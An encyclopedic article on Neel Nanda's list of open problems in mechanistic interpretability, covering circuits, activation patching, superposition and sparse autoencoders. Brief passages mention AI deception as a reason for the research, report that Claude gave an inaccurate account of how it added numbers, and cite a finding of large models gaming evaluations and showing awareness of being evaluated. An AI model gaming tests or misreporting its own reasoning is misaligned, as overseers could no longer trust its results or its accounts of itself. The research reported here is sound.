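# Neel Nanda's "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability"

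## What the list is, whom it was for and who took it up

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of posts in which the researcher Neel Nanda set out research problems for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Nanda began publishing it in December 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much AI safety research first appears. His index lists eleven posts: a guide to getting started, an introduction, and nine posts of problems, one for each area.

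Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting a huge collection of numbers to improve its outputs, and the finished network works without anyone knowing how. All the numbers can be inspected, but they are unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work back from them to an algorithm a person can follow. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda compared the field to biology because training, like evolution, produces intricate structure with no pressure to make it readable.

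### A phrase on its way through a model

Most of the problems concern transformers, the type of network behind GPT-style language models. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied a task small enough to follow from end to end. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" and worked out how it predicts W, then V, then Z.

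The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Wreck" makes two tokens, a capital W with the space before it and then "reck". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, at its own position in the text. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer of the model reads from it and adds something to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each layer holds two kinds of part. Attention heads, 12 to a layer, move information from one position to another. MLP neurons (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron") process the information at a single position. Leaving out a normalisation step, the attention heads of layer *i* change the residual stream like this:

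x_(i+1) = x_i + Σ_j h_ij(x_i)

Here x_i is the residual stream before the heads act, and h_ij is head *j* of that layer. The heads' outputs add up, so it makes sense to ask what any one head contributed.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Across 800 made-up acronyms, the correct letter's logit was on average 2.22 higher than the highest logit among the wrong capitals. A gap of that size makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the most probable wrong capital.

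A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable task. The circuit for these acronyms consists of eight of the model's 144 attention heads. Four of the eight contribute most to the prediction. At the opening bracket they attend mainly to the W of "Wreck" and raise the logit of a plain "W"; one step later they attend mainly to the V of "Vibe", and so on. García-Carrasco and colleagues located the heads by activation patching, in which they copied internal values from a run on an altered phrase into a run on the original and checked whether the prediction got worse. When they then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, the model did the task slightly better than before.

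The field's other basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally. Features can be odd. Nanda's introduction shows a neuron in a one-layer model that seems to respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and mentions another that responds to numbers when they implicitly describe groups of people.

### Why Nanda wrote it

Chris Olah's work on image models had drawn Nanda into mechanistic interpretability, and Olah was later his boss at the AI company Anthropic. By December 2022 Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently, and he would soon join DeepMind. He thought the field was very young and "full of low-hanging fruit", and he wanted to back that opinion with specifics.

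Nanda gave two reasons for caring about the work. The first was safety. A capable model that is deceiving its users may produce the same outputs as one that is trying to help, so telling them apart requires looking at how the outputs are produced. The second was that GPT-3 could more or less speak English, yet nobody knew how to write such a program in ordinary code. He wrote that this fact "offends me".

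Nanda wrote the list for people with little or no research experience, among whom he had noticed two opposite mistakes. Some believed they had to master a long list of skills before trying research. Others expected it to be easy and took getting stuck as proof that they weren't cut out for it. He answered that the bar for starting is low, but that learning to do research well takes years, usually with a mentor. He therefore advised beginners to pick a problem that excited them, try to make progress, and count the project a success if they learned a lot, even if it produced nothing else.

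Nanda selected the problems with newcomers in mind. He said that he had favoured concrete problems on which they could make progress, and had left out many directions that might matter more but were harder to define. It would therefore be unfair to judge the list as a ranking of the field's most important questions.

### Grades, stars and nine categories

Each of the nine problem posts opens with a motivation, often long, on why the area matters and how Nanda thinks about it. The post then gives practical tips and a short set of resources, followed by the problems. Nanda hoped that reading only the motivations would give someone a decent overview of the field.

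Every problem carries a difficulty grade:

- **A**: a good first problem, taking a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B**: within a beginner's reach, but a substantial project of at least several weeks.
- **C**: harder or vaguer, roughly an intern's project of two to three months.
- **D**: ambitious and exciting but only a rough idea, so that planning it is a large part of the job.

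Some problems have a range of grades, such as B–C, where Nanda saw an easy version and a hard one. Stars and bold type mark the problems he found most exciting. He described the grades, and especially the time estimates, as rough guesses and said the stars reflected his personal taste.

The tracker that readers use to follow the problems has 339 numbered rows, more than the 200 in the title. Jay Bailey, one of those readers, built it as the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and a contributor called Kunvar turned it into a filterable document on the Coda platform, titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The number is higher partly because the tracker divides the problems so finely. For instance, four consecutive rows cover how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two, and each suggests a different place to look.

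| Category | Rows | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Reverse-engineer one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Explain how GPT-2 Small predicts three-letter acronyms |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Find the method a small transformer learns for five-digit addition |
| Polysemanticity and superposition (neurons with several unrelated meanings; more features than dimensions) | 45 | Check whether information about position gets dimensions of its own |
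| Training dynamics | 38 | Explain why a model learns five-digit addition in separate jumps, one per digit |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | Look for heads that take over when a researcher deletes another head |
| Image models | 18 | Find families of related neurons in later layers |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Explain why a trained agent pursues the wrong goal in a new environment |
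| Learned features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that respond to complex concepts, and test the guess |

The two largest categories, features and techniques, make up more than a third of the rows. Image models, where much of the early work took place, have the fewest. Nanda noted that most researchers had moved on to language by then.

### What people did with the problems

One column of the tracker lists finished posts, papers and other documents, and another lists people who are working on a problem or would like to. Readers submit entries as comments, and the tracker's maintainer approves them.

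About 19 of the first 98 problems in Bailey's spreadsheet list existing work; the count is approximate because a couple of cells are garbled. These include six of the 38 problems on circuits in the wild and about eleven of the 33 algorithmic problems, but none of the 23 on toy language models. Difficulty seems to have mattered a lot. Eight of the 13 problems with a plain A grade link to existing work, compared with eleven of the other 85. That is roughly what one would expect if most people who took up the problems were beginners with a few free weeks, but most of those A problems are also algorithmic, so the effects of grade and subject are hard to separate.

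Signs of activity are scarcer further down the list. The last five categories in the Coda version hold exactly 200 problems, and only one of those problems has a named sign-up, from a group reimplementing a reinforcement-learning paper in April 2023. The Coda version lacks some of the spreadsheet's entries, so the true number of sign-ups may be higher.

A problem may have been solved even if its row in the spreadsheet lists no existing work. Problem 2.4, graded B, is about three-letter acronyms. Its row lists no existing work and has only one entry, from a Discord user who was working on it in July 2023. Yet García-Carrasco and colleagues presented their eight-head circuit in 2024 at AISTATS, an established machine-learning conference. Their paper cites TransformerLens, the software library that Nanda started for this kind of research, but not the list. They may never have seen the list,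 or may not have thought a blog post worth citing.

A filled cell also doesn't mean that the problem has been solved. Problem 2.37, on how addition works, is in a group about larger language models, but the work listed for it includes two posts on toy transformers that do two-digit subtraction. An explanation of transformer addition linked in the same row is also linked under problem 3.8, so the 19 filled rows aren't 19 separate pieces of research. The person who filled in problem 3.4 describes the linked work as a partial solution. The column shows only that relevant work exists, and some of that work might have happened without the list, so the tracker can't show how much or how little the list caused.

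### The list and the growth of the field

The field certainly grew. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, estimated that it had gone from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds by the time they spoke. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced the first academic workshop on the subject, at one of the main machine-learning conferences, and called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. A second followed at NeurIPS 2025, another major conference. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third at ICML 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno reported that over 600 people attended the second. Plenty of people attend workshops on subjects they don't work in, so attendance is a better measure of interest in the field than of the number of researchers in it.

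It is much harder to say how much of this is owed to Nanda's list, but there is good evidence that organisers and teachers showed it to newcomers. In January 2023 Alignment Jam (2023) ran a weekend hackathon on mechanistic interpretability with Nanda as speaker, and its page directed participants to his "200+ research ideas". The hackathon drew 15 submissions. One extended Neuroscope, Nanda's website of the texts that most activate each neuron, and another reported a single neuron in GPT-2 Large for the word "an". The page doesn't record which teams took their question from the list, but the tracker shows one later case, in which the row on continuing sequences such as "1 2 3 4" links to preliminary work from another Alignment Jam event. A computer science course page at Calvin University also included the list's introduction among the opening readings for student projects in spring 2023.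 The same reading list was still up in spring 2025, with a warning that the content had not been fully revised for that year.

When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list of project ideas, it described earlier lists, including Nanda's, as "very useful for people breaking into the field".

None of this shows that the list made the field larger, because other things were drawing people in at the same time, including some of Nanda's other work. O'Rourke and McDougall ran the second round of ARENA, a six-week training course in alignment engineering, in May and June 2023. They based much of its interpretability material on Nanda's open-source work, which is separate from the list. Participants rated that chapter highest, and O'Rourke and McDougall attributed part of the subject's popularity with new researchers to the abundance of teaching material. They also cited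 other attractions, including fast feedback, modest computing needs and open problems, so the list's influence is hard to separate from the rest.

Nanda also mentors junior researchers through MATS, a programme that pairs them with established ones. In a 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he counted 50 people mentored in three years and more than 30 MATS papers. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page gives a later total of about 60 scholars, though elsewhere it says about 50. For MATS, at least, named people can be traced from the programme into jobs. But entry is competitive. In the 2025 call, Nanda planned to take about 32 candidates into a first phase and about eight of those into the second, and some arrived having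 already written strong papers. Even for MATS, it's unclear how much of the outcome is due to training and how much to selection.

The list plausibly helped some beginners find a first project. Its other effects are hard to separate from those of the tutorials, software, mentoring and laboratory hiring that went on around it. The acronym paper suggests that the software may have spread more widely than the list, but it is only one paper. A survey asking researchers how they chose their first problem would be better evidence than anything in the tracker.

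### The notice of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a notice at the top of the introduction calling the sequence "fairly out of date". He no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, though he hoped it might still have some historical use. As an example of its age, he noted that the list doesn't cover sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Apollo Research made a similar complaint when the list was just over a year and a half old, saying that many of its ideas no longer matched what some researchers saw as the frontier.

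Nanda also wrote that he hoped to find time for a second version one day. In January 2025 he co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a collective survey with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions. Meanwhile, newcomers kept using the old list. Between August 2024 and May 2025, at least five people signed up in Bailey's spreadsheet for problems that Nanda had stopped recommending, one of them for five-digit addition.

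## Circuit problems and the TransformerLens library

Four of Nanda's nine problem posts are about finding circuits. They cover toy language models with a few layers, real models such as GPT-2 Small, small networks trained on one algorithmic task such as sorting a list, and the techniques and software this work requires. When Nanda wrote the posts, he counted perhaps three published examples of well-understood circuits in language models, and he wanted at least 20.

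### Toy models and the library behind the list

Nanda trained and released 12 toy models to accompany the first of these posts. They have one to four layers, and each size comes in one version with only attention heads and two that also have MLP neurons but use different activation functions. A fifth of their training data was Python code, which is more regular than prose. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output goes directly into the logits, so problem 1.1 is for a beginner to reverse-engineer a single neuron as completely as possible.

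The best argument for toy models was the induction head, which Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic had found in two-layer attention-only models. An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. For example, when a text that has mentioned "Harry Potter" reaches "Harry" again, a head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at the position of "Potter", that the previous token was "Harry". The induction head uses this record to attend from the new "Harry" to "Potter", and raises the logit for "Potter". Nanda reported finding such heads in every model he had looked at. They are easy to detect by giving a model a string of random tokens twice and measuring how strongly each head attends, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. He ran the same code on 40 models to map their induction heads.

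The TransformerLens library made this possible. A researcher loads a model by name, runs some text through it and caches every internal activation. The researcher can then run the model again with functions that edit, replace or remove activations at chosen points. Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic, which had a good internal tool called Garcon. He was frustrated that the public tools helped people use or train models but did little to help them look inside.

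The list relies heavily on TransformerLens. The library includes the toy models, and Nanda tells beginners to copy a tutorial notebook that uses it instead of starting from scratch. A reader can try a result on another model by changing the name in one line of code. This is largely why problem 2.17, on whether five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random seeds learn the same circuit, could get an A grade.

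TransformerLens is still in use, though Nanda's list is no longer current. Larson (2026) announced a major rewrite in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026, two months after taking over from Bryce Meyer as primary maintainer. Earlier versions rebuilt each type of model inside the library, so support for new models lagged and every rebuild could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, and supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The loading function in Nanda's posts still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. The old loader rescaled and centred a model's weights by default and the new one doesn't, so an experiment from an old tutorial can give different internal numbers with the new loader. In spring 2026, the *transformer-lens* page on the package index depscope listed version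 3.1.0, with about 19,000 downloads a week.

Researchers have other options for very large models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that lets researchers access a large model's internals without each having to host the model. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) works on models of up to a trillion parameters. In its developers' test, it was about 45 times faster than TransformerLens at saving one layer's activations while a 30-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 completions, but they ran the test on the computing cluster they had tuned it for. It reads and edits only the residual stream, which rules out much of the head-by-head work described below. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, another fast tool from 2026, can access 34 points inside a model.

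### Who gets the milk

The post on real models is mostly inspired by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification. A programmer could solve it by listing the names, dropping any that occur twice and printing what remains. A beginner could find out what the model does as follows.

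The first step is to choose a second prompt that differs from the original in one respect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and keeps everything else the same, including the number of tokens. Comparing the two runs then cancels out whatever they share, such as the prediction that a name comes next.

The next step is to measure the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name across 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the correct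 name's average probability was only 49% because such sentences can also continue with other words.

The third step is direct logit attribution. Because the parts' contributions to the residual stream add up, the logit difference can be split among them too, apart from a normalisation step:

logit difference ≈ Σ_c o_c · (u_Mary − u_John)

Here o_c is the vector that part *c* added at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the directions the model uses to compute each name's logit. Each head gets a signed score. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a related method, path patching, which changes only a head's direct route to the output. Three heads near the end of the model pushed strongly towards the correct name, and two pushed against it. The first three, which they called name movers, attend to a name and copy it. When they fed a name through one of these heads alone,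 that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Attribution only covers the last link in the chain, though. It can't explain why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, because the heads responsible work earlier and affect the output only through other heads. For that, the beginner needs activation patching, here in the opposite direction to the acronym study. Copy one activation from the original, "clean" run into a run on the altered, "corrupted" prompt, and see how much of the original answer comes back:

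(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching one activation raises the corrupted value to +1.5. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, which means patching that activation restored three quarters of the effect. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference.

Some scores are certain in advance. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the third name ("John" in one, "Mary" in the other), so patching the whole residual stream there must give 1. Patching the final position after the last layer must also give 1. The useful layers are those in between where the effect moves from the third name to the final position, because some head there must be moving it.

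Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others use that signal to reduce the name movers' attention to John, and the name movers copy the remaining name. The detectors include induction heads, a role that would have been hard to guess from their behaviour on repeated text.

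### Backup heads

Deleting a head to test whether it matters can mislead, although it seems simpler. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in the same circuit, other heads that normally do little of the copying, which they called backup name movers, took it over. If a name mover contributes 2 to the logit difference and its backups add 1.5 once it is removed, the total falls by only 0.5. A researcher who looked only at that drop would conclude that the head hardly mattered.

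In his post on techniques, *200 COP in MI*, Nanda concluded from this that if deleting a part ruins the model's performance, that is decent evidence that the part matters, but if nothing happens, a backup may have taken over. But GPT-2 Small fails at any task without its first MLP layer, so we learn little about a particular task from seeing the model fail at it when that layer is deleted.

The choice of replacement value also affects the results. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Patching can also miss information that a head uses. If the head needs two pieces of information and the researcher restores only one at a time, the score can be close to zero for both.

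Several problems arise because nobody knew why backups existed. Problem 2.18 is whether earlier heads in the circuit also have backups, and 2.23 is whether dropout causes them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which might lead the network to develop backups. Problem 2.24 is to look for backups in GPT-Neo, because it was trained without dropout.

### Addition on a clock face

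The post on algorithmic tasks takes its main example from Nanda's own work on modular addition. He had trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Small models trained on tasks like this can show "grokking", where they memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly get the new ones right.

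Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. The model represents each number as a point on a circle, by its sine and cosine at an angle ω = 2πk/n, where *k* is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs using the school identity

cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and its counterpart for sines, which amounts to turning the first point by the angle of the second. The logit for each possible answer *c* is a sum of terms of the form cos(ω(a+b−c)), one for each of several values of *k*. When *c* is right, every angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and the sum is at its highest.

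With a single frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For n = 100 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With k = 23, an answer off by one scores only 0.13, but an answer off by 13 scores 0.998. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 1.12 for an answer off by one and 1.68 for an answer off by 13.

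Knowing the algorithm let Nanda look for it during training. He found that the circuit that generalises had been growing throughout the time the model seemed stuck. Performance on new examples jumped only when the model lost its memorised answers, which had been obscuring the circuit's effect.

### Addition in larger models

In the algorithmic post, Nanda guessed that none of the trigonometry from modular addition would generalise to real language models, because "Modular addition is weird!" But in problem 2.35 of the post on real models (2.37 in the tracker), he asked how models such as GPT-J do two-digit addition, and suggested looking in the residual stream for sines and cosines of the sum, with ω = 2πk/100.

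Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something very close to that. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1 8B 98.0%. Each model represented a number as a combination of circles and a straight line that together form a kind of helix. The circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 (k = 50, 20, 10 and 1 in Nanda's notation).

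A curve can fit the activations without playing any part in the calculation, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix by patching. In GPT-J, restoring the real activation for the first number raised the right answer's logit by as much as 8.34. Patching in the helix's nine-number approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose compression of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. Patching in the helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, so the circles accounted for most of the helix's effect.

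They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits.

Nanda's suggestion therefore held up well, and better than his guess in the other post, but the evidence has some limits. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. They traced the steps in detail only in GPT-J, and how the neurons perform the rotation is less certain than the representation itself. The helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on multiplication by 1.5, division by 5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

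In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a less tidy mechanism in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, using features that behave like entries in a memorised addition table. Together the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so the last-digit path is at least compatible with a circle of period 10, but a lookup table isn't a rotation. The two studies used different methods on different models, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

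Neither account gives carrying much of a role, and a direct search found little evidence of it. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for activations that record whether to carry. Moving the right activations from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method predicted the model's answer in 66% of such tests, and in Gemma-2 2B the results were at chance. A model that rotates whole numbers may not use a carry, though the methods could also have missed it.

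### From the largest number in a list to a proof

Problem 3.5, graded A, is to work out how a small transformer picks the larger of two numbers. Its July 2023 entries in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* link to a notebook on the maximum of a whole list and to an attempt by Jason Gross to formalise the result in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Gross and colleagues published a more developed version in 2024 as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every input gives one, but for lists of four numbers below 64 that means about 17 million runs. Someone who knows how the model works can skip most of them. If a head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, a proof can rely on the head's behavior instead of checking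 each list. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small models and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This offers a way to score an explanation without relying on anyone's opinion of it, which Nanda had asked for under the heading of gold standards of evidence. However, small, patternless errors in the weights add up and weaken the guarantee.

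### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads through a long series of manual experiments. Nobody could do that for every behaviour of a large model, and in *200 COP in MI* Nanda called automating the search "the holy grail". He also warned newcomers not to rush into automation, because there were too few well-understood circuits to test an automatic method on. He thought researchers might need 20 varied ones first.

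*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) presents an algorithm that treats a model as a network of connections between parts. It works back from the output, replaces the value passing along each connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. When applied to GPT-2 Small on a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

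Testing connections one at a time gets slow as models grow. Attribution patching, which Nanda helped introduce, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch from a few runs. Mueller and colleagues compared such methods by building circuits of many sizes and measuring the fraction of the full model's logit difference that each circuit kept. This fraction has the same form as the patching score above. A method's final score is the average distance of this fraction from 1 across all sizes, so 0 is best.

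| Method | Names task, GPT-2 Small | Names task, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The fast approximations are nearly perfect on the familiar tasks but noticeably worse on school science questions, which Mueller and colleagues included partly because hardly anyone had studied them in this way. They also tested the methods on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at identifying that circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A circuit can evidently reproduce a model's behaviour without consisting of exactly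 the right parts. The methods also produce a list of connections, and a person still has to work out what those connections do.

### Do toy problems teach anything about large models?

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that the field relied too heavily on toy tasks and hand-picked examples, and had produced few tools an engineer would want to use. Nanda had raised much the same objection in his posts, writing that the names task could be criticized as a cherry-picked example in a tiny model.

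Nanda replied that researchers can use small models to find circuits that recur in large ones, and to test techniques where they can check the answer. He also thought beginners should learn on problems chosen to be tractable. He guessed that the lessons carry over to large models well enough to justify a lot of exploration, as long as people keep checking that they do.

Addition is the best evidence for Nanda's side. Researchers used an idea from a one-layer transformer to decide what to look for in models with six to eight billion parameters, and they found much of it. Induction heads had already helped in a similar way with the names task. But both ideas were only carried over from one neat task to another with a single correct token as its answer. Even the names task may not have one standard solution, since Nanda noted that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size as GPT-2 Small, seems to do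 it by combining MLP layers. Casper's complaint about usefulness also stands, at least for the circuits described here, because nobody worked them out in order to fix a model. Nanda later gave up on complete reverse-engineering as the main goal.

Some behaviours may not appear in small models. *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 work by Read and colleagues, who found a 750-billion-parameter model gaming its evaluations and a trillion-parameter model showing awareness that it was being evaluated. They didn't find the same in smaller models. A beginner with a free notebook can't study these behaviours in a toy model unless someone first trains one to show them.

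## Problems on superposition, neurons, training and game-playing agents

The circuits for the names task and for acronyms consist entirely of attention heads. MLP neurons hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but when Nanda wrote the list he thought the field understood them poorly. The obvious way to study a neuron, finding the texts that activate it and seeing what they have in common, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that fires on both poetry and dice.

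In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, Nanda described superposition as the leading explanation for polysemanticity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. He thought superposition had to occur in at least one place, because GPT-2 Small can distinguish about 50,000 tokens with a residual stream of only 768 dimensions.

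### Two features in one dimension

Many of the problems build on a toy model that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. It compresses a list of features, x, into a smaller number of hidden dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result. The vector b holds adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

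The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the hidden number is the first feature minus the second.

| Features | Hidden number | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The model perfectly recovers a feature that appears alone, because the ReLU removes the −1 in the other feature's output. When both features appear, they cancel and the model recovers neither.

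Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features appear. Suppose each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one is active in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases and both in 0.05² = 0.25%, so the average squared error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. If the model used its only dimension for the first feature alone, it would lose the second whenever that was active, and the average error would be 0.05, ten times as large. If each feature were active half the time, the two arrangements would be equally bad. The hypothesis therefore predicts superposition mainly for rare features. More features lead to more complex arrangements, and five features in two dimensions can end up at the corners of a pentagon.

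The toy model only compresses existing features, whereas neurons also compute new ones. Nanda thought it was more important to understand how a layer could compute more features than it has neurons, but he was "way more confused" about this. He also warned that toy models are easy to get wrong. In his own first attempt, he put the ReLU on the hidden layer instead of the output, and the model learned a large positive constant so that the ReLU had no effect.

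Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but it is not the only possible explanation. Suppose one neuron represents the sum of two features and another represents their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic, yet there are as many neurons as features and no information is lost.

### What Nanda asked about neurons

Nanda wanted well-studied cases from real models. One B-grade problem is to find a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer model and work out how the model distinguishes between the neuron's meanings. Another is to find every neuron that represents one of those features, so that patching just those neurons stops the model from detecting that feature. In the last post of the sequence, on features in language models, he asked whether any neuron keeps a single meaning over its whole range of activation, not just where it fires most strongly.

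Nanda suggested starting with his Neuroscope website, which lists the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron. For instance, neuron 456 in one of his one-layer models fires on "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on arts and crafts blogs. A beginner could browse until a neuron looked interesting, guess what it responds to, then try to disprove the guess by typing new text into an interactive version.

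That second step matters because top examples can mislead. Earlier researchers found a neuron in BERT, an older language model, whose top examples were about song lyrics in one dataset, historical events in another and taking objects out of containers in a third. Guesses can also be too broad. Nanda gave the example of someone mistaking a fork neuron for a cutlery neuron.

Other problems are about getting rid of superposition. Problem 4.42 is to train a small language model whose MLP layers are 100 times as wide as its residual stream, which should leave enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Nanda noted that this might not work, since the model could use the extra neurons to learn very niche features and put those in superposition too. Problem 4.44 is to take a trained model, make ten slightly noisy copies of every neuron in one layer, and train that layer further to see whether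 the copies specialise.

Nanda helped answer some of these questions. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from a model's activations using only *k* neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information, whereas a probe that needs several neurons shows that the model has spread the feature across them. In real language models, they found some neurons that seemed to have a single meaning and other features in superposition.

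### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder, missing from the list, dominated work on superposition over the next two years. It takes an activation vector x from the model and rewrites it in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder, on the first line, turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d, which serve as a dictionary of directions. Training minimises

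‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on using dictionary entries. A large λ gives short descriptions that lose information, and a small λ gives accurate descriptions with too many entries to read.

The two-feature model above shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the hidden number is 0.7 and the dictionary contains +1 and −1. The autoencoder could represent 0.7 as 0.7 × (+1), or as 1.7 × (+1) plus 1 × (−1). Both are exact, but the penalty is 0.7λ for the first and 2.7λ for the second, so training favours the first. That is correct if only one feature was active, but wrong if the first feature was at 1 and the second at 0.3. The method therefore relies on the same assumption as superposition, that features rarely appear together.

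Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an early report on this idea in December 2022, the month Nanda's list began to appear. Nanda didn't name it in the superposition post, but he later added a note recommending work on sparse autoencoders because it "substantially changes the landscape" of which problems matter.

### Getting a language model to describe neurons

Problem 6.39, a one-line problem in the post on techniques, is whether GPT-3 can spot the trends in a neuron's top examples. Within months, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) answered this on a much larger scale, using the newer GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 was given texts with a neuron's activations marked and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire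 on each token of a text, and the explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

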